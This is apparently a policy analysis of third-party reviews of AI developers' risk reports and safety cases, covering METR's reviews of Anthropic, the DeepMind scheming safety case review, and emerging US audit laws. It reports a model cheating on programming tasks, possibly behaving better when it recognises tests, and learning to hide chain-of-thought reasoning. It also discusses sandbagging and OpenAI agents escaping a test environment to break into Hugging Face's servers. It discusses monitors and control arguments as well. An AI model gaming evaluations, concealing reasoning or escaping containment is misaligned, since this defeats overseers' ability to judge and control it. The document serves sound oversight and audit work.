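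METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of ten assumptions. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, and people monitoring the chain of thought will see less. Anthropic replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could hardly have found this problem from the report alone.

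METR planned to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is little protection against a developer that wants to mislead. METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer's attempt to game the review.

METR's main objection in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* was that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests and behave better than usual. METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it doubt whether the tests had caught everything. For example, the model had cheated in more than 10 per cent of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks.

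In private answers to METR, Anthropic said that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the risk that a model could automate research and development (R&D). A model that did AI research by itself might advance the field faster than people could make the results safe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the work of even its entry-level researchers, and that the risk was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work could no longer show the model's limits because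 it scored too well on them, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model carry out long tasks.

| Answer | At first | After Anthropic's follow-up | As Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
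| Unlikely within three months (below 50 per cent) | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic contacted the five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different, which may be true, but it had still counted a missing answer as a no.

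METR had missed this in March, when it criticised the survey but wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned of the missing answer in correspondence during the May review.

The follow-up could also move the result in only one direction, because an employee who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake would not have received a message about it. METR rated this a minor issue. Anthropic's summaries of the conversations did not suggest strong pressure, but METR saw only the summaries. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by contacting everyone, or a few people from each group.

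A more serious fault was that the lowest available answer was "below 50 per cent". An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. Even 16 genuine answers in that box would have shown only that each person thought the replacement less likely than not, which is too weak to support a finding of "very low" risk.

METR counted the small number of respondents as another minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the research staff and had all immediately said no, about 17 per cent of the staff could still have disagreed, by the same calculation as for TÜV Austria's tests (0.83¹⁶ is about 5 per cent). But a larger sample would not have fixed the question, because even if 200 people had chosen the same answer, Anthropic still would not have known whether they meant 45 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

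METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge a model's effect on their work. In a 2025 trial, it had found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. METR feared the opposite error at Anthropic, that employees would underestimate the model's effect, but the trial still shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

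The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It opened by telling employees that their answers were a main input for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher safety level in Anthropic's policy. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR recommended that the survey use neutral wording, include more respondents, and offer either an option for a chance below 1 per cent or a space to enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long each person had used the model, and to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as research spending and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

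### From the first materials to two versions

The May review began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement to its report. The supplement contained an internal review, some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the full review on 14 April. The list was useful because Anthropic could answer each point before METR had settled its overall judgement. The NRC's requests for additional information serve the same purpose, but the NRC normally publishes each one. Outsiders know about the Slack exchange between METR and Anthropic only from METR's account.

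On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original covered Anthropic's report as it stood that day. The updated version took account of two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make:

- Anthropic would state that one employee had never directly answered the key question. METR removed a significant issue for this.
- It would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's scaffolding. Without that word, Anthropic had slightly overstated what the survey ruled out. METR removed a minor issue for this.

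The corrections fixed how Anthropic presented its evidence, so METR no longer had any issue with the adequacy of the information, but they did not make the survey more informative. Four significant and three minor issues remained, all about the reasoning, and METR reached the same conclusion in both versions.

METR removed the two issues before Anthropic had published the corrections. An auditor of the press would normally wait for the revised manual before closing a finding about gloves. But METR published both versions on 8 May, recommended that readers use the original, and promised another update if Anthropic's final text materially changed its opinion. This protects readers well, because they can still see the record of a mistake after the developer corrects it, whereas TÜV Austria's customers see only the certificate.

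### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D, but was uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low. AI systems might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. This would fall short of full automation, but it could still greatly speed up AI progress and create many of the same dangers.

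Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before they automated dangerous work in areas such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. Anthropic had left out the step between evidence and claim, which was also missing from the template for AI cyber risk that Feakins and colleagues criticised.

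METR accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence. It had measured the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used the model. This helped, but METR still needed the evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

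Suppose the press company's main evidence was a poll of its own engineers, but the auditor had tested the camera and knew that other factories had used it for months without it missing a hand. The auditor could reasonably believe the camera was safe and still reject the file.

Evidence from public use cannot justify a model's initial release. METR's agreement also applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

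### Minor, significant and critical issues

METR grades each of its disagreements with a report as minor, significant, or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that it probably affects the key conclusion. METR reported no critical issues in its first three reviews.

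Britain's nuclear inspectors also use three grades, but they grade a shortfall by whether it could prevent approval of the design, while METR grades a problem by whether it changes METR's own view of the risk. A developer can therefore submit inadequate evidence for a correct conclusion without receiving a critical issue, as happened in May. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would probably have requested much more information from Anthropic and rated some issues as critical if Anthropic had not provided enough.

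In a certification scheme where the developer must prove safety, the auditor should send such a file back. The NRC treats a missing analysis as a significant deficiency even if its staff suspect the reactor is safe. METR could make its grades clearer by adding one for whether the report would be convincing on its own.

The March review has an additional label for issues that Anthropic resolved in private correspondence. Readers can see what concerned METR about these issues, but not always how Anthropic answered.

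### Judging what Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic removes some passages from the public versions of its reports. Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for doing so in its first report: the text could help people misuse AI, or it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would bring too little public benefit. METR read the full text and judged the redactions by four criteria:

1. **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
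2. **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any redacted passage matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The fourth is the most useful to an outside reader because it shows whether the hidden text affects the dispute. In 2025, the only material redactions concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models and how it differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended a summary, and Anthropic added some information to the public report. METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power behind this part of the argument.

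The March 2026 report had five redactions. METR thought publishing the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and do little to improve public understanding of the risk, although part of one passage could have been public with little downside. METR also suggested a more accurate label for a passage that Anthropic had removed for "public safety reasons", because operational security was also a reason.

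These criteria cover only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. The report that METR reviewed in May had no redactions, yet it relied heavily on confidential tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of that evidence. A developer could therefore avoid these criteria by leaving sensitive evidence out of the report, so METR should also apply them to important omissions.

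### Confidentiality and Anthropic's veto

METR receives this material under a non-disclosure agreement and limits which of its staff can see it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Anthropic reads each review before publication. It made no changes in October 2025. METR understood informally that Anthropic was checking for leaks of confidential information and not approving the conclusions, and considered this reasonable.

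Anthropic could also veto publication of the March and May 2026 reviews, but did not. Its only redaction was in March, when METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR could disclose any redactions, and Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way. That made the veto less dangerous, since people would have noticed if a review never appeared. But they would not have known what it contained, and a reviewer who expects a veto may soften criticism in advance. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact information but not block a review.

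METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used those models, and METR wrote the assessment itself.

| | Reviews of March and May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk assessment | Anthropic, and METR reviews it | METR |
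| Power to stop publication | Anthropic could veto the review | None, but a company could leave before approving any disclosures |
| Control over confidential evidence | Anthropic could redact it, and METR could disclose that it had | Each company approved what METR could publish about it |
| Access to the text before publication | Anthropic reviewed it | Companies received a courtesy draft a week before |

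A company could leave the project without METR announcing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It challenged only some of the redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing these pressures, but an auditor with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to compromise in these ways.

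### Who reviewed the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. On its release, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trust should at least ask for one next time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does include Claude's review of the section on misalignment, but a model can hardly provide an independent review of the risks from models like itself.

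METR later reviewed two sections. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and a right to redact, and used neither. The review came out on 20 October, but METR had agreed to it before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. METR expected different terms in future.

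METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November and drew on extensive confidential data. METR concluded that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more consequential than the one in May, because a threshold is supposed to warn the developer before the risk becomes high.

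The same day, METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In May, METR had complained that Anthropic's argument missed this kind of acceleration. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

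METR could disclose that these redactions existed, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently, but they cannot check it. METR's better access probably improved its judgement, but readers have to take more of that judgement on trust.

The August report also covers biological and chemical weapons. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no review of that section, probably because METR lacked the relevant knowledge of such weapons, as it said in May. A complete outside review would need at least one more organisation.

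### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Reviews of this kind depend on employees being willing to talk to the evaluator. In October 2026, a dispute broke out at OpenAI over such contact. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August.

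OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what they had shared or with whom.

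The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no more details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

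The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to fire people who leak secrets, even to a trusted evaluator, and OpenAI may be unable to describe the material without revealing it. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for how he did something it had asked him to do. Even if his account is inaccurate, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

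After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress addressed a similar problem by letting Boeing's certification staff contact the FAA directly and forbidding Boeing to interfere with their work. Before a review starts, an AI company and its evaluator could agree in writing which employees may speak to the evaluator, what they may share, and who decides in unclear cases.

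## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six outsiders then reviewed the argument, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, and the whole review took roughly four person-months.

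These reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, whereas METR and Anthropic exchanged questions and drafts for weeks. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started, and the reviewers gave it a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no harmful aims, which would have been much harder. It argued that the model lacked the skill to do severe harm even if it had such aims. This is called an inability argument, and it rests on two premises:

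- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and what setting it is running in, and being able to use that knowledge) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. But the argument fails if either ability alone is enough for severe harm. For example, if a model could do severe harm with stealth alone, showing that it lacked situational awareness would not rule out that harm. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities.

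### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the study's authors, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. The study is therefore a useful demonstration of the method but not a neutral test of it.

Assurance 2.0 builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence, as in the safety case for the press, but its rules are stricter. For example, each step needs a "side-warrant", a statement of why the step is justified. DeepMind attached some test results to claims with no argument in between.

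The reviewers then looked for defeaters, reasons a step may fail. A rebutting defeater, such as a recording of the camera missing a hand, suggests that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that nobody in the trials wore gloves, suggests that the evidence does not support the claim. A developer can respond with new evidence or a narrower claim. Under Assurance 2.0, a case is complete only when no remaining credible doubt could change its conclusion.

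The six reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence each other. Together, their notes already contained many of the problems that the full review later developed. Two reviewers then took one branch of the argument each, checked every step, and criticised each other's work. The published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind deserves credit for that, but it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

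The reviewers also did their own analysis of how the model could contribute to severe harm. They used this analysis to decide how strict the review should be and to look for dangers that DeepMind had missed. Some of the dangers they found, such as human error and ordinary unreliability, did not require scheming.

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case with their own claims and evidence. They argued only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, not that the model would cause it. One counter-case was about the tests and another was about human oversight. The third was that DeepMind had assessed only the product. Good test scores are of limited use if the company does not also control updates to the model, protect its testing software, and give safety staff enough authority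 to resist commercial pressure.

Counter-cases take longer to write than a list of defeaters, but they show the developer which doubts are serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

### The claim about human oversight

DeepMind chose "top human-level" stealth as its threshold by comparing the model with a company's employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to do the same. This reasoning depends on a claim in DeepMind's diagram that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm".

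The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two clear ones:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

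Nobody needed exceptional stealth in either case. Staff had access to an important system, and the usual controls failed to stop a bad change.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion.

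Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate, hidden harm. They still refute the claim as written, because "cannot" allows no exceptions. They also cast doubt on the threshold, since a harmful change that passes review by mistake might also pass if someone made it deliberately. But two accidents do not show how often oversight fails, and DeepMind could still defend the weaker claim that oversight usually works. The reviewers mention a closer match to DeepMind's concern only in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader deliberately hid his positions.

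Next, the reviewers checked DeepMind's evidence for the claim. The diagram listed "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past. Even if it had, DeepMind would also have to assume that companies will supervise AI agents at least as closely as they supervise employees, and that the agents are similar enough to people for the comparison to hold. DeepMind had itself given reasons to doubt both assumptions. For instance, agents work much faster than people, and companies may save money by checking them less.

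The reviewers suggested that DeepMind either lower the stealth threshold or restrict its claim to a particular setting and provide evidence that oversight works there. The second option would turn the case into a control argument, which relies on safeguards around the model to prevent harm whatever the model tries to do. DeepMind's case already depended so heavily on oversight that the reviewers wondered whether it was really an inability argument.

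### How strongly the tests supported the claims

DeepMind had five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. For each claim, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Broad claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
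| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | The model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably show the specific behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate | The model lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The safety case needs the broad claims, and the tests supported those only weakly.

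For example, suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95 per cent of the time, and a model that has it, but in a form the test hardly measures, fails 70 per cent of the time. A failure is then only about 1.36 times (0.95/0.70) as likely for a model that lacks the ability as for one that has it. If the chance that the model lacks the ability was 50 per cent before the test, one failure raises it to about 58 per cent.

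Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by about 29 and raise the chance to 97 per cent. But the reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests essentially measured whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. That left about three distinct tests. Three failures multiply the odds by only 2.5, which raises the chance to about 71 per cent. Treating all eleven tests as independent is a mistake similar to counting 299 frames from one video as 299 trials of the press.

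The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's safety case, and that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, although this may measure persuasion more than stealth. The human scores DeepMind used for comparison came from very few people. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, but its staff would probably use it with other software, tools and stored memory. DeepMind also had no safeguard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

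The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said the exercise made them think harder about it, but they did not find the ratings directly useful. They recommend the exercise only if there is time. DeepMind would probably learn more from being told that it had three distinct tests instead of eleven than from a rating of "weak".

### What the missing dialogue cost

The reviewers had to fill in basic facts about the system. DeepMind said its case covered "internal deployment", but didn't say whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also didn't say which teams would use the model, what tools the model would have, or who could stop it. The reviewers wrote their own description, which divided the system into 11 components, including the model's memory, its monitors and the people overseeing it. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one component, the language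 model itself.

The reviewers also had to produce their own risk analysis and decide how critical the system was. DeepMind may already have had some of this information, and it could easily have answered the question about Google. The reviewers concluded, partly from such guesses, that the case needed very strict standards, although they thought the risks would be substantial even if only DeepMind used the model.

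With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing system description and risk analysis, as NRC staff can at the acceptance check. They noticed many of the problems on their first reading, so an early rejection could have saved much of the four person-months.

Some of the extra work was still worthwhile, because reviewers who analyse the risks before they see the developer's analysis are less likely to overlook what the developer overlooked. The team recommends this even when the developer supplies a full analysis. The bigger problem is that the published review contains no reply from DeepMind, so nobody outside the company knows which of the 20 defeaters it could have answered.

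### Recommendations for reviewers and developers

The reviewers give both parties detailed advice. Reviewers should:

- find out which decision the safety case supports and which risks it covers;
- set out to show that the system is unsafe, because the developer has probably been looking for reasons to think it is safe;
- work separately before they discuss their findings;
- examine every step, including the sources behind it. DeepMind cited two sources for an "expert consensus" that severe harm requires situational awareness, and one of them also describes failures that do not require it.

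Developers should:

- describe the exact model version, its tools, its users and the oversight it will have;
- provide a list of hazards, targets for reducing them, and an estimate of the risk that remains;
- explain how they chose each test and pass mark, and why the results should apply to real use;
- identify the weakest parts of the argument, and state what changes would make the case invalid;
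- give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence, and respond to their challenges over several rounds.

The advice about changes is particularly important for AI. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. But situational awareness and planning also make a model more useful, so DeepMind's engineers were presumably trying to improve some of the abilities that the model lacked according to the safety case.

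The reviewers also recommend that the company, not named employees, be the author of a safety case used for a deployment decision. This makes criticism less personal, but one person should still be accountable for the decision. A follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), proposes that this person write a statement of what they do and do not understand about the system, then take tests on it, for example by predicting how the system would behave. The team designed such tests but has not tried them out.

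The follow-up also shows why a developer's customers need better safety cases, using the example of a hypothetical robotics company that wanted to write product code with an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5. The company could not rely on DeepMind's case, which covered only internal use and still had unresolved defeaters. The case also concerned harm above roughly $1 billion, by the reviewers' definition, while the company wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

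The critics had to write their own control argument, and they too found it hard to write a complete safety case. At the end of the 12-week trial, 17 of the 18 defeaters they had listed were unresolved, and they had not justified their own safety target of one in 10,000. They recommend that AI developers supply a safety case for the model as a component and state the conditions under which the case holds, as suppliers of car and railway parts do. The rule about orange gloves at the press is one such condition.

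### Whether the reviewers used a fair standard

One objection is that the reviewers judged a research paper as if DeepMind had used it to approve a product, and they acknowledged that they could not tell whether it had. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's public summary of the model, cited the paper. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Google DeepMind (2025) also said that it reviewed safety cases before external launches when models reached relevant critical capability levels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any.

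The objection is fair for some of the criticisms, since few people would expect a research paper to include a full list of hazards or a plan for monitoring the model until it is withdrawn. But a research paper still needs to support its conclusion, so the objection does not apply to the criticisms of the oversight claim or the tests.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the argument that severe harm requires both abilities and used the same tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. At the time, Google did not tie these results to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

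In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches it, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it for high-risk work inside the company. If the model stays below this level and all the others, Google considers its risk acceptable. The reviewers had studied the previous version of the framework, but their criticism is more relevant under the new one, because a poor test of these abilities could now lead to a wrong decision about a release.

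The framework requires a supplemental safety case only when a model reaches a critical level, which is higher than a tracked one. Google can therefore release a model because it seems to fall below the critical level, without writing a safety case for outsiders to examine. Google should publish at least a short one even then. The reviewers could challenge the claim about human oversight only because DeepMind had written it down. This also answers the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

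### Whether behavioural tests can support such claims

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testers cannot show from behaviour alone that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective in every test produces the same results as a model that has none. They accept that behavioural tests are good enough to measure bias or show that a model has a particular ability.

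DeepMind's claim was about a missing ability, which is easier to test than a hidden objective. One success shows that a model can do something, while repeated failures suggest that it can't, provided that it tried and had suitable tools. Assuming that the model tried is usually reasonable, but it is harder to justify in tests of situational awareness, because a model that recognised the test might have a reason to fail it. DeepMind's conclusion therefore partly assumes what the tests were supposed to show.

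The reviewers also argued that behavioural tests alone could never be enough for a system capable of severe harm. They said such systems typically need a failure probability of about one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a black box. Aviation uses that figure for catastrophic failures, but AI has no agreed limit. If society accepted a higher risk, tests could provide more of the evidence, though they would still have to resemble real use.

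Defenders of behavioural tests say that good tests and a safety case can together give regulators useful estimates of risk, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail much better than they understand how AI models fail. They want developers to add evidence from inside the model, which could come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

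That is impressive, but if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A probe might also detect something that often accompanies deception rather than deception itself. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining it with two other kinds of evidence: experiments that alter parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. Outside auditors rarely have the access this requires, and some of the methods are not yet practical for the largest models, so the proposed voluntary pilot is sensible. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without such evidence.

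Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments may soon be obsolete for the most capable models, citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Developers would then have to rely more on control arguments. An auditor can test a control fairly directly by staging harmful actions and counting how many the safeguards stop, much as the auditor of the press puts a dummy hand in front of the camera.

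## US audit rules for frontier developers, and who should pay the auditor

Google DeepMind was never required to answer its reviewers, and METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic agreed. American lawmakers have started to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois has passed a law, a federal bill would go further, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. In all three cases, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

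### The Illinois law

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws, but the Illinois act was the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The earlier laws rely mostly on what developers disclose about themselves.

The act's audit rule applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity, its internal governance, and the risks of using its own models internally. Each developer must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model.

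The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the framework, and must not have a financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

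The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in January 2028. Illinois developers therefore have about 13 months to find auditors in a field that barely exists. Some other states are starting with the auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license them, and California's legislators want a state register of AI auditors and a ban on audits by anyone not on it, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Connecticut has chosen to run a pilot.

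### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
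3. An external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Only the board committee has to act on the auditor's report. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI firms should police themselves.

The companies and the government agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, then set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committee will "aim" to meet by then.

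The auditor will thus start work up to a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls being audited. That is manageable if the auditor doesn't help draft those standards, since it would otherwise be checking its own work. A bigger problem, which Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, is that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

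### Whether the framework is adequate, and whether the developer follows it

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give every new model 50 questions about making biological weapons, and to release the model only if it answers fewer than 40 correctly. An auditor confirms from the records that the developer ran the test, and released the model after it scored 31. The developer has followed its framework. But if the questions came from an undergraduate textbook, the score is weak evidence of whether the model could help a trained microbiologist.

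An audit like the one in Illinois could confirm that this company kept its promise without assessing whether the promise was any good. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, assigns these two checks to different auditors.

The yearly compliance audit covers "large" frontier developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material departures from it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to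 read them on its premises.

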